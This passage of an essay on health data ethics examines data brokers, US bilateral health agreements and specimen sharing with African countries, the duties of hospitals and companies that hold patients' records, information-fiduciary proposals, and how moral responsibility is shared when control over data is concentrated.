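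Everyone in this arrangement can gain, including the patients. An algorithm may spot an illness that a busy doctor has missed. Most of the interviewees thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but they mostly worked in or with the industry, and none took part as a patient. The brokers also got permission to use the records from the doctors, one of whom said the clinic's managers first presented this as entirely voluntary and later took it more for granted.

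A patient sees a doctor to find out what would help her, but here a drug company has paid to influence which patients the doctor looks at and for what. The unfairness lies mainly in that influence, not in the money. According to one doctor, the drugs involved were mostly new and expensive, and companies had little reason to promote older ones. A patient might never learn that her doctor raised her illness because a company had paid for it, and sending her a few dollars for the use of her record would not change that. The conditions that Winkler and colleagues propose would prohibit the marketing uses entirely.

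### When whole countries supply the data

A country can be a data generator by analogy, when its people's illnesses produce data that a foreign government wants. In September 2025 the United States announced an "America First" strategy for global health, after dismantling its aid agency, USAID. *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes the five-year deals that followed, in which countries promise to spend more on health while American aid declines. *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, lists 36 countries that had signed by October 2026, 25 of them African.

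#### The terms

The United States also sought separate agreements on data and on specimens, such as blood samples and the genetic sequences of viruses. *First look*, by Bass, reproduces the American model agreement for specimens. The agreement requires a country to start sending material within five days of a request, and lets the US government pass it to up to ten American companies or other outside bodies. A country that does not comply may lose aid.

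The agreement lasts 25 years, five times as long as the funding. Either side can leave with a year's notice once the funding agreement has ended, but the United States may keep using what it already has. Bass reports that the model agreement on data also runs for 25 years, and that its terms remain in force for another decade if a country cancels it. The State Department has not posted the signed data agreements, so it is hard to check how closely they follow the model.

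Some of the data have nothing to do with outbreaks. In an assessment republished by allAfrica (2026), Human Rights Watch found that all seven funding agreements it examined give the United States broad access to information so that it can check whether its aid pays for abortions. Countries that refuse could lose between $124 million (Liberia) and $1.8 billion (Nigeria). Human Rights Watch fears that officials will restrict even legal abortions to protect the funding.

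In return for a country's specimens, the model offers access to any vaccine, test or treatment developed "primarily" from that material. The United States would meet its own needs first, then give priority to that country's request and try to supply the product at no more than the price the American government pays. All of this depends on available funds.

Bass points out that this may be worth little. Developers often combine samples from several countries, so perhaps no country's material would count as the primary source. A patient with one recording among a million faces the same difficulty, since every contribution matters but none is decisive. The promised price may not help much either. Bass notes that an injection that prevents HIV costs $28,000 a year in the United States and $55 in low-income countries.

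Some governments negotiated better terms. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) compares seven signed specimen agreements with the model agreement. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda improved the clause on benefits, and the United States must tell them when it shares their samples. But their versions also drop the limit of ten recipients, so more companies could receive the material. Only Nigeria and Uganda secured a promise of credit in publications.

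#### Refusals and revisions

Zimbabwe rejected its deal in February 2026. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, complained that the country would supply "the raw materials for scientific discovery" with no assurance of getting the products. He added that the United States had not offered to share its own epidemiological data, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe Back Away From Prescriptive US Health Deals*. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health aid to Zimbabwe (Zimba, 2026, *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*). Namibia reportedly rejected some of the clauses too. The United States is phasing out its HIV funding there, though neither government has publicly linked this to the rejection.

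Zambia had even more to lose, because an American programme paid for 84 per cent of its HIV services in 2024 and 1.3 million Zambians take HIV medicine, according to Cullinan (2026), in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*. An earlier draft of the health agreement would have required Zambia to share specimens for 25 years, according to Health GAP's *Zambia’s Draft Memorandum of Understanding With the U.S. Government*. After ten months of delay, Zambia signed a revised version on 8 October 2026 that left out the clauses on specimens and individual patients' data. The United States will contribute $1.52 billion over five years, according to Zimba (2026), in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*. The countries will still exchange the data needed to monitor the programmes, according to Al Mouahidi (2026), in *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health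 funding after revising data-sharing terms*.

Other countries might not have been able to hold out as Zambia did. Zambia has large deposits of copper, lithium and cobalt, and is still negotiating a separate minerals agreement with the United States. Cullinan quotes a leaked State Department memo that recommended showing a willingness to withdraw support from Zambia "on a massive scale". American officials deny that the health deal was ever tied to minerals. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Zambia got better terms on data by conceding something else.

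#### The Kenyan court case

Kenya was the first country to sign, in December 2025. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya said at the time it had not agreed to share specimens, and would share data only if its regulators approved and the data related to work the United States supported. A consumer federation, COFEK, and a senator, Okiya Omtatah, still challenged the deal in court. COFEK argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or supervise data once they were abroad, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026).

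The High Court suspended the deal within weeks. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension while the case continued, because it feared irreversible harm to people who relied on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). On 8 December the High Court declared both the health agreement and the related data agreement void. The judge, Patricia Nyaundi, refused the government's request to delay the ruling by 30 days for consultations (ABC News, *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal*, 2026).

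KELIN, a Kenyan health rights group, reports in *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya – USA Health Cooperation Framework … Unconstitutional* (2026) that the court objected because the government had committed Kenyans to a binding deal without meaningful public participation. The court did not need to decide whether Kenya was getting a fair return. But the ruling exposes a weakness in treating a country as a data generator. The data come from patients, and a government that trades the data for aid is acting more like a hospital than like a patient. Patients might have refused a deal even if it was good for Kenya's health ministry.

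#### Does the United States exploit these countries?

The American government has a reasonable case for some of the clauses. Mich Coker, its senior diplomat in Zambia, argues that helping Zambia to detect outbreaks quickly protects people in both countries. Another official, Jeffrey Graham, says the United States is asking for no more data than under earlier aid programmes, and sometimes for less (Gawel, 2026, *Inside the Zambia Health Funding Agreement*). Any donor also needs figures to see whether its money is working. None of the countries had a right to unlimited American aid, and they may well be better off with these agreements than without them.

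These arguments work best for data that the funded programmes need, and do less to justify long-term access to specimens, especially when the expected products go to Americans first. The practice isn't justified just because earlier programmes may have collected as much. If fast sharing protects everyone, the United States has reason to share its own data too.

The claim that a conditional offer cannot be worse than no offer is weakest here. The United States had paid for HIV treatment in these countries for about two decades, and people who stop taking the medicine can become ill and die. A donor may reduce its aid gradually, as the new agreements provide, but threatening to end it suddenly in order to obtain specimens uses patients' dependence as a bargaining tool. On Goodin's account, that would be exploitation even if the countries received a good price for the specimens. It is uncertain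 how well this describes the actual talks, since most were private, but the model agreement does make aid conditional on supplying specimens.

African governments have proposed a collective alternative in negotiations at the World Health Organization. Under their plan, as Public Citizen summarises it, manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their relevant products during a health emergency, half as donations and half at cost. Countries would receive these products according to need, regardless of who had supplied the samples. No one would have to prove that a vaccine came "primarily" from a particular country. Governments were still negotiating in December 2026, according to Patnaik (2026) in *A Closer Look*.

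Refusing to share has secured such terms before. In 2006 Indonesia, then the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization because it had no assurance of access to the resulting vaccines. Five years later, the organisation's members agreed on a framework that ties sharing influenza viruses to access to vaccines and other products. Indonesia had leverage because its samples, like Moore's cells, were hard to replace. It also risked other people's health, since a delay in studying the virus could have led to deaths anywhere.

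### Paying patients or returning the benefits to the public

Paying patients directly would acknowledge that they supplied something of value, and they could spend the money as they like. But in the example with a million recordings, even a company that gave away a tenth of the £9.99 million would have only about £1 for each patient, and sending a million payments could easily cost more than the payments themselves. The hospital would also have to know whose recording was whose, as with dynamic consent.

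Payments large enough to matter to poor patients would also pressure them to sell their records, while richer patients could afford to keep theirs private. Poor people would then be overrepresented in the database, and the resulting products might work less well for everyone else. Patients with rare diseases are a partial exception, because a company may need their particular records and a substantial payment could be fair.

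A collective return avoids most of these difficulties. The same tenth of the database's value would give the health service about £1 million to spend. The return could also be cheaper products or published research. A collective return fits the reciprocity argument well because the company gives something back to the system that made its product possible, including the patients whose records it did not use.

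Sagkriotis distinguishes fees that only cover the cost of providing data from arrangements that generate a profit. A fee that only covers the hospital's costs gives patients nothing extra. A larger fee gives the hospital a reason to approve more projects and ask fewer questions, so the people who decide on access should not depend on the income.

A public return can also fail to compensate those who take the greatest risks. Cheaper software helps a patient no more than anyone else, even if she fears that a violent former partner could trace her through her data. And where many people lack health insurance, a discount for hospitals may never reach the patients whose records made the product possible. Even if the software company gave the gallbladder patient's hospital a generous discount, she might still be unable to afford her next operation there.

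## What do data collectors and data utilisers owe patients?

A patient can have claims on a hospital or a company even if neither owes her money. If the software company loses the gallbladder patient's recording, she can complain whether or not the company ever made a profit. What she can demand, and from whom, depends on why anyone owes her anything. The surgeon has met her and agreed to look after her, while the company's engineers have done neither and may not know her name.

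### Four grounds for duties

Patients tell doctors things they would tell few other people because they expect doctors to use the information to help them. In a US survey cited in *Stakeholders' perceptions of personal health data sharing*, 78 per cent trusted health professionals to keep their data private. Klugman argues in *Hospitals Selling Patient Records To Data Brokers* that a hospital betrays this trust when it sells patients' records. Klugman adds that the buyers have no comparable duty to the patients, which seems mostly right, since the gallbladder patient never placed any trust in the software company. But someone who hears a secret from a doctor knows that the doctor was free to pass it on only with conditions attached. A company that accepts confidential recordings therefore takes on the hospital's promise to keep them confidential, though not the surgeon's duty to look after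 the patient's health.

A second ground for these duties is vulnerability. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have special responsibilities towards anyone whose interests depend heavily on what they do. On this view, even a doctor's duties come from the patient's dependence rather than from a promise. Hartzog (2023), in written answers to the US Senate, notes that some areas of American law also scale duties to the vulnerability of the trusting party. A company that never meets the patient would also owe her duties, in proportion to the harm it could do her. If the company can easily identify her, she is almost as vulnerable to it as to the hospital. If her file is truly anonymous, she is hardly vulnerable at all, though the company could still draw damaging conclusions about people like her.

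Companies also benefit from patients' data, and reciprocity requires them to give something back. But this benefit does not explain all of their duties. A start-up that goes bankrupt without selling anything has gained very little, but it still has a duty not to leave the recordings on an open server.

The capacity to prevent harm explains this better. Only the start-up can secure its server, so it should, even if it has never met the patients or earned money from them. But this capacity alone is too broad a basis for duty, because it could also oblige any computer expert who happens to notice the fault. The start-up's duty is stronger because it created the risk by taking the files. The capacity to prevent harm also matters for future patients, who have not yet trusted anyone or supplied any data.

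### Seven duties, applied to the filmed operation

| Duty | Who bears it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Hospital and company | Trust, vulnerability |
| Disclosure of uses and deals | Hospital, with information from the company | Trust, vulnerability |
| Limits on purpose | Hospital sets them, company keeps to them | Trust, vulnerability |
| Security | Everyone who holds a copy | Vulnerability, capacity to prevent harm |
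| Sound analysis | Company; hospital for accurate records | Capacity to prevent harm |
| Return of important findings | Company alerts hospital, hospital tells patient | Capacity to prevent harm, benefit |
| Not leaving useful data unused | Mainly the hospital | Capacity to prevent harm, benefit |

Confidentiality allows the surgeon to discuss the film with colleagues treating the patient, but not to show it to the patient's employer. An engineer at the company who recognises a neighbour in one of the files must keep quiet about it. The hospital must also check who is asking for records. Axios' *Why health data sharing is leaving patients exposed* (2026) reports that Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and three American health systems are suing the software company Health Gorilla. They allege that it gave access to third parties posing as healthcare providers.

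#### Disclosing data deals

Hospitals, data brokers and health record companies often make data deals that they do not publish, and even clinicians and researchers may not know how widely the data are shared, according to *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*. Kusterbeck reports that most of the American organisations in one study had no specific policy on sharing clinical data externally, even with companies. Crowson, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The need to develop health data transaction disclosure requirements to balance transparency*, consider existing regulation inadequate for such deals. They propose a standard report for each deal, stating what data the parties share, who receives them, and how the deal may affect patients' care or privacy. They also want these reports available in several languages and on several platforms.

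The hospital that filmed the gallbladder operation might report that it had licensed 4,000 videos, with patients' ages and symptoms, to a named company for five years to build software that rates surgeons. It should also state what it received in return. Patients may want to know if the hospital holds shares in the company, because it would then have a stake in the product's success.

Such reports would be useful even if few patients read them, because journalists and patients' groups could. But they would not let a patient refuse, and a hospital could publish a misleading one. Klugman's proposal that hospitals announce a sale months in advance would at least give people time to object. *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, a set of guidelines from a patient and public advisory group, recommends publishing the criteria for access. Outsiders could then check whether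 a hospital had followed its own rules.

#### Purpose, security and analysis

If the company's agreement covers only the rating of surgeons, it must go back to the hospital before using the videos to develop a test for a clotting disorder, and it must not sell predictions about patients to insurers. Klugman is stricter and regards any use beyond care and quality improvement as a breach of trust unless each patient agrees. That rule would stop a well-protected study of kidney damage whenever researchers could not reach every patient, which seems too strict if patients know about such research and can opt out. But the hospital has to enforce the limits it sets. Inoue, responding to the sale listings for UK Biobank's data, argues that oversight should continue after an organisation has approved access.

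Everyone who holds a copy of the data has a duty to keep it secure, so the hospital still has that duty after it shares the files with the company. It could avoid part of the problem by letting the engineers work on the hospital's computers, so that no copies leave the building.

Sound analysis mostly protects people who are not in the data. If the company trains its software mainly on operations on slim, otherwise healthy patients, the software may give low marks to surgeons who accept difficult cases, and some surgeons might then turn such patients away. The philosopher Mackenzie Graham warns that tools built from unrepresentative data can be ineffective or even dangerous for the groups that are missing. In *Data for sale*, Graham (2021) would let independent regulators decide whether a dataset is representative enough, since a company has an interest in saying that it is. The hospital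 has to supply accurate records, because even a careful company cannot correct a wrong diagnosis it has no reason to doubt.

#### Findings that matter to the patient

The company's software might pick out a suspicious patch on the patient's liver that the surgeon overlooked. The company should alert the hospital, which should have a specialist look at the film and then tell the patient, unless she has said she would rather not know. Nobody can warn her if the film is fully anonymous, so the hospital should explain this before she chooses anonymity.

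The duty to report a finding should apply only when the finding is reliable, serious and something a doctor can act on, because a weak statistical hint could lead to months of worry and an unnecessary biopsy. The duty also does not require a company that measures how surgeons move their instruments to search every film for cancer.

#### The harm of leaving data unused

Surgeons occasionally cut the bile duct by mistake during gallbladder operations, which can cause lasting illness. Suppose this happens once a year at each of 20 hospitals, and all the operations are filmed. Each injury may look like bad luck on its own, but comparing the films might show that the surgeons all misread the anatomy in the same way. If the films stay on separate servers, surgeons will go on making the mistake, and the next injured patient will probably never learn that the hospitals could have prevented the injury.

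Hospitals therefore have a duty to use data that could prevent serious harm, whether or not patients have a duty to supply them. This duty is weaker than the duty of confidentiality, because hospitals have limited money and cannot do every worthwhile study. It also does not oblige them to give the films to any company that asks, since the 20 hospitals could study the films themselves.

### What data holders think of patients

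Mouton Dorey, Baumann and Biller-Andorno (2018), in *Patient data and patient rights*, interviewed 22 people in Switzerland who ran, reviewed or commissioned clinical registries, which are databases that follow patients with a particular disease or treatment. Eleven were physicians, seven were policy-makers and four sat on or advised ethics committees. The interviewees worried about wasting data in "data cemeteries", and considered failing to use data as bad as misusing them. They also talked at length about the law without being asked. When the interviewer put down a card marked "moral obligations", most looked at it, touched it and moved on to another card.

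All the interviewees accepted that patients have rights to information and privacy, and that patients own their data. Yet many believed that patients did not care about registries or could not understand them. One policy-maker guessed that less than 1 per cent of the population could think about such questions abstractly enough. None of the interviewees would accept patients on a registry's steering committee, and some said that a patient's presence would only be an "alibi". Doctors who treated patients themselves were generally keener to inform them, partly because patients who trusted the registry were more likely to stay in it.

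These interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, 19 of the 22 interviewees were men, and most had medical training. We cannot tell from them how common such views are now, even in Switzerland. But the belief that patients cannot understand is doubtful. Members of the public discussed these questions in detail in NHS England's deliberation, and Mouton Dorey and colleagues point out that community representatives already help to govern registries in Australia. The belief is also convenient for hospitals, which have less work to do if they think explanations are pointless. Patients have reason to want protection that does not depend on the attitudes of the people who hold their data.

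### Trust and confidence

British surveys suggest that people have become warier of sharing data with companies. Graham cites one from 2016 in which 59 per cent supported doing so for health research, and one from 2020 in which fewer than a quarter would share anonymised data with a for-profit company. The questions differed, so wording may explain part of the fall. Governments often respond that companies must earn the public's trust, but Graham thinks patients should not have to trust companies at all.

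In Graham's terms, people who rely on something merely act as if it will happen. A passenger relies on a bus and may be annoyed if it is late, but has no reason to feel betrayed by the driver. Trust also involves a belief about the other person's motives or commitments, and makes betrayal possible. Confidence is reliance backed by assurances from a wider system. Drivers go through a green light because they have confidence in the traffic rules, without knowing the character of the drivers waiting at the red light.

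Companies are poor candidates for trust. Their commitments to shareholders may conflict with patients' interests, and outsiders can hardly tell what motivates them. Even a well-meaning company may be wrong about what is good for patients. Trust between friends is valuable for its own sake, but patients want a company to handle their data properly, whatever its motives.

Graham describes four features of a system that would deserve confidence: transparency, accountability, representation and a clear social purpose. For the filmed operation, the hospital and the company would sign an agreement that set out the project's purpose and who could see the recordings. Independent auditors would visit the company and publish their findings, and the hospital would cut off access if the company broke the terms. Patients or members of the public could sit on the committee that approves projects.

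This does not remove the need for trust, as Graham accepts. Patients still have to trust their doctors, and trust the auditors and regulators to interpret the rules. That is an improvement if the auditors gain nothing from the company's sales. However, people can have confidence in a system that does not deserve it, as those who relied on NHS England's description of Palantir's access did. Rules also tend to lag behind new uses. When the company discovers something its agreement does not mention, the patient is still vulnerable to what it does next, so the company still has duties to her. A good system makes a company more likely to fulfil its duties, but does not create them.

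### Should the law require loyalty?

A fiduciary manages something valuable on another person's behalf, as a trustee manages an orphan's inheritance. Fiduciaries must act with care and loyalty, and at the very least may not use what they hold against the person they serve. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, points out that doctors and lawyers already owe such duties when they handle patients' and clients' information. Balkin would extend these duties to some online companies that collect personal data, and adjust them to the kind of dependence each company creates.

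Balkin's *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) adds that the duties must "run with the data". A company that passed on personal data would have to make sure the recipient was trustworthy and had the same legal duties. This matters most for the gallbladder patient, because the duties would also bind a software company she has never dealt with. DeMuro and Petersen, in *Managing Privacy and Data Sharing*, apply the idea to holders of healthcare data. Quinn (2025), in *Are Your Secrets Safe?*, would require developers of healthcare AI to act in the best interests of the people whose data they use, instead of relying on consent.

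American courts have treated doctors as fiduciaries more readily than hospitals. But in April 2026, a federal court in Missouri let two patients pursue a claim that the hospital group Ascension Health had breached a fiduciary duty by failing to protect their data, according to AHLA's *U.S. Court in Missouri Says Ascension Health Can’t Shake Breach of Fiduciary* (2026). The ruling means only that the claim can continue. Imposing a fiduciary duty on companies that receive the data later would probably require new legislation, and LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* argues that Balkin's idea is valuable mainly as a basis for such legislation.

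#### Loyalty to patients and to shareholders

Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the idea suits large online platforms. Facebook's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also point out that a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook does not need to track people to connect them. Khan and Pozen fear that talk of loyalty will distract lawmakers from the companies' market power and their dependence on advertising.

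Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the two duties fall on different parties. Directors owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, while the company itself would owe Balkin's duty to its users. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must seek profit within the law. If the law required a company to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to make it comply, even at a cost to shareholders. Courts also give directors wide freedom to judge what serves shareholders in the long run. The investment firm BlackRock already owes fiduciary duties to its clients while its directors owe duties to its shareholders.

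Tuch's reply answers the legal objection. Shareholders in a food company might profit from cheaper, unsafe ingredients, but food safety laws do not put its directors in an impossible position. The reply is less successful against the practical objection, because companies would still be tempted to misuse data and patients would seldom notice if a company did so. Tuch accepts that strict duties could force companies to change how they make money, and thinks this might be good. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) emphasises that lawmakers would still have to decide how strict the duties should be.

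Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker for the surgical software company than for Facebook. The company needs the recordings to build its product, and it can profit by selling it to hospitals without harming the patients. But loyalty raises a different problem, because software that rates surgeons does nothing for a patient whose operation is over. If the company could use her recording only in her best interests, as Quinn's wording suggests, it might not be able to use it at all, and much medical research would have to stop.

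Balkin's minimum, that a fiduciary must not use information against the person it concerns, fits medical data better. It would forbid the company from identifying the patient or selling predictions about her health to insurers, but allow research that helps other people. Khan and Pozen might call this a weakened version of loyalty, and the company would owe the patient less than the surgeon owes her under medical ethics. The duty would still protect her after her recording had been passed on several times and after she had signed a vague consent form, provided the law did not let her waive it.

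### When confidentiality conflicts with saving lives

One registry manager in the Swiss study wanted to include patients unless they objected, because gaps in the data would make the registry less useful for improving care. A data protection officer put individual privacy first. The manager saw this as a conflict between two moral obligations. The seriousness of such a conflict depends partly on the disease. Another interviewee worried much more about confidentiality for people with HIV, who may face discrimination, than for transplant patients, whose condition is usually known to others.

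Suppose a group of clinics treats 10,000 people with HIV and has promised them that nobody outside the clinics will see their names. Researchers suspect that a common combination of drugs damages the heart. To find out, they need to use identifying details to link the clinics' records to hospital and death records. The study would probably prevent ten deaths a year.

Breaking the promise could also lead to deaths. Interviewees in *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* warned that people who lose faith in confidentiality may avoid going to the doctor. If leaving care raises a patient's risk of dying by two percentage points a year, the study's benefit disappears once 500 patients, or 5 per cent, stay away. If 100 left, the study would still save eight lives a year on balance, but if 1,000 left, it would cause ten more deaths a year than it prevented. These numbers are invented,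 and real clinics could not predict how many patients would leave. The calculation also leaves out patients who survive but lose a job or a relationship because someone learns of their diagnosis.

The clinics can avoid most of the conflict by changing the study's design. A small independent team could link the records and give the researchers files without names, on secure computers. That team would still see the names, so the clinics should ask every patient they can reach for permission. For patients who have died or can't be traced, an independent committee could reasonably allow the linkage, because the added risk is small and the possible benefit is large. The clinics should leave out anyone who refuses. If so many refuse that the study becomes useless, the researchers should look for data elsewhere, because overriding thousands of refusals would very likely drive patients out of care.

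An emergency does not necessarily change this. If early results suggest that the drugs are killing people, the clinics, which already know who takes them, can call those patients in without giving their names to anyone else.

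## How does moral responsibility shift when control over data is concentrated?

A hospital and a company can both accept these duties and still disagree about who is to blame when a patient is harmed. Suppose the software company advertises its product by publishing 200 sample videos. One shows the gallbladder patient's operation, with her age, the date and a note that she has hepatitis C. The hospital removed her name from the file but left the date, and its agreement with the company did not prohibit publication. The company's website names the hospital. On the day of the operation, the patient had posted online that she was at that hospital to have her gallbladder out. A colleague sees the post and the video, realizes they match, and tells their employer that she has hepatitis C.

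The colleague was the only person who meant to expose her, and probably deserves the most blame. The hospital and the company may also deserve blame, because the colleague could not have exposed her if they had handled the file more carefully.

### Cause, knowledge and choice

Zwitter lists three conditions for blaming someone for an outcome. The outcome must result from what they did. They must have known the consequences, or at least should have known them. And they must have had an alternative that would not have done them greater harm. Zwitter takes the list from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The current version of that entry calls freedom to act probably the most important condition and one of the most contested.

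In this example, everyone helped cause the exposure. Without the patient's post, the hospital's file or the company's advertisement, the colleague would have had nothing to match. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome if they were involved in it and could have avoided involvement. By that test, the patient shares responsibility because she could have chosen not to post. But most people would want to know whether she had any idea of the risk before holding her responsible.

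The patient was not responsible, because she did not know that the video had left the hospital. The hospital's data staff had probably never seen her post, but they should have known that a surgery date can help identify someone, since patients often tell people when they are having an operation. The company should have known this too, and it knew that the file was about to go on a public website.

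As for choice, the patient could have kept her plans to herself but had no reason to. The hospital could have deleted the date in seconds. The company could have advertised with videos from patients who had agreed to appear, though finding them would have cost money. Zwitter excuses a party whose alternative would have meant "greater harm for itself", but does not specify what the harm must be greater than. If any loss counted, a company could excuse almost every shortcut by citing the expense of avoiding it. The condition makes more sense if it means weighing the company's loss against the harm it risks causing. By that standard, a modest advertising bill would not excuse exposing someone's hepatitis.

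### Culpability and liability

According to Zwitter, the ethics of Big Data sometimes moves away from personal moral agency and in other cases increases the "moral culpability" of those who control the data. In *Surgical Data Science*, Neumuth cites Zwitter but merges these separate cases into a single change that might take control away from individuals and "increase moral liability of those that have control over the data".

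Culpability and liability mean different things, though Neumuth may have intended one as a simple paraphrase of the other. Culpability is blameworthiness, which requires some fault. Liability, in a moral sense, means that others may fairly demand something of a person, such as repair or payment, and it does not always require fault. If a careful driver's brakes fail without warning and the car knocks down a neighbour's wall, the driver is not culpable, but the neighbour can reasonably expect help with the wall. Tannenbaum, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, argues that people can be morally responsible for a harm even if they did nothing wrong or blameworthy. Such responsibility can still affect who should pay. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make someone pay compensation varies with their responsibility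 for the harm.

To get from control to greater culpability, the argument needs something like these steps:

1. The hospital and the company decide what goes into the file and who receives it.
2. A party that decides these things can usually prevent re-identification at a reasonable cost.
3. It also knows the risk, or could discover it with reasonable effort.
4. A party deserves blame if it fails to prevent a harm that it could have prevented at reasonable cost and should have foreseen.
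5. The more control a party has, the weaker its excuses for failing.
6. The hospital and the company therefore deserve more blame as their control grows.

Zwitter's essay supplies the first step, and its three conditions amount to the fourth. The second, third and fifth are missing.

Those who control data often, but not always, have the power to decide what happens to them. General practitioners under England's care.data scheme held the records but could not lawfully refuse to hand them over. A firm that stores encrypted files it cannot read is in a similar position. Control over data supports blame only if it includes that power.

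The ethicist Kirsten Martin's view, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the third step some support. Martin argues that a company that sells software for a particular use takes on an obligation to understand that use, because it knows how it designed the product and chose to sell it for that purpose. The surgical software company likewise knows which details it published, but it is less likely to know what else about the patient is online.

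The fifth step is plausible because those who control a lot of data usually also have the means to protect it. A small clinic that has never shared a file may not know that dates can help identify patients. A company with recordings from 300 hospitals can afford a specialist to check them, and one careless habit there endangers far more people. If the company publishes a date anyway, it has much less excuse than the clinic.

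An argument for greater liability needs only the premise that anyone who exposes other people to a risk for their own purposes should help to put things right if the harm occurs. The company would then owe the patient help even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A conclusion about liability therefore offers patients more than one about culpability. It is also easier for a careful company to accept, because it does not imply that the company did anything wrong.

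### Acting on what others make possible

The patient would probably have been more careful with her post if she had known about the video. She could have known only if the hospital or the company had told her. Zwitter calls this "dependent agency", an ability to act morally that depends on what other actors make possible.

The idea draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* uses "infraethics" to mean arrangements that are morally neutral in themselves but make good or bad conduct easier. For example, a hospital's list of patients' email addresses lets the hospital warn patients after a leak, but it also lets a thief threaten them.

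Hospitals and companies depend on others too. A surgeon who promises that a film will stay private relies on the hospital's computer staff to keep the promise. The company might offer as an excuse that it relied on the hospital to de-identify the file, but an engineer could have opened the file and seen the date, which the patient could not do. Dependence excuses people only for what they could not reasonably check or change themselves. Zwitter describes dependent agency as "entirely dependent on other actors", which exaggerates even the patient's case, since she still chose what to post.

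As control becomes concentrated, more people depend on fewer organisations for accurate information. The National Data Guardian, for example, could advise properly on Palantir's access to NHS records only if NHS England described that access correctly, and for a long time it did not. When an official misses a problem because of such an error, some of the blame should shift from the official to the organisation that supplied the wrong information.

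Zwitter concludes in *The Network Effect on Ethics in the Big Data Age* that ethicists may have to redevelop norms made for individuals so that they fit networks. Dependent agency alone does not seem to require such a drastic change. A person who depends on others for information or options has less knowledge or less choice, and the usual conditions for moral responsibility already take both into account. Those conditions are harder to apply when many people each do something small.

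### The problem of many hands

In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients over about two years and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed display and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she got used to ignoring them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person.

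When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It can arise because outsiders cannot find out who did what, in which case better records would help. It can also arise when everyone knows who did what, but no single contribution seems bad enough to explain the harm.

The published video could raise both difficulties. One hospital employee exported the file, another wrote the export program, a lawyer drafted the agreement, and someone in the company's marketing department picked the 200 samples. The hospital might well blame the employee who exported the file. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The managers who never paid for a check on dates would escape attention.

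Helen Nissenbaum warned in the 1990s that people too readily accept many hands as an excuse. She also noticed that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for how well those products worked. The surgical software company would do much the same if it claimed ownership of everything it had built from the recordings but insisted that the hospital was responsible for any identifying details in them. Nissenbaum wanted everyone connected with a harmful outcome to answer for their part in it, because searching for one person to blame and hold liable excuses the others.

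Concentrating control over data makes it easier to identify the responsible organisation, but may do little to identify the responsible people within it. If one company ran every hospital's data exports, patients would know which organisation to ask. However, a large company has many employees, and outsiders may find it harder to see who decided what inside it than to trace a file between two hospitals.

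### Measuring each party's contribution

Some harms result from acts that would be harmless on their own. Suppose a hospital, a company and a disease registry each release a file about the same patient. The hospital's file gives the date of her operation, the company's gives her age and blood values, and the registry's gives her district and diagnosis. No single file identifies her, but any two together do. Floridi would call these releases a distributed moral action. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that calling responsibility for harms from AI "distributed" does not show how to distribute it, and the same applies here.

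Two computer scientists offer a formula. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the party's own act became decisive. A party whose act did not help to cause the outcome scores 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

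If all three organisations release their files, the patient would be identified even without the hospital's file. The hospital's release becomes decisive if one of the other two withholds its file, so k is 1 and the hospital scores 1/2, as do the others. If only the hospital and the company release files, either could have prevented the identification by withholding its file, so each scores 1. If a single file were enough to identify her and all three organisations released theirs, the hospital's choice would matter only if both of the others withheld theirs, so each would score 1/3.

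In general, when n parties release files and m files are enough to identify the patient, k is n − m. The table gives some results.

| Files released | Files needed to identify her | k | Score of each party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 98 | 1/99 | about 1 |

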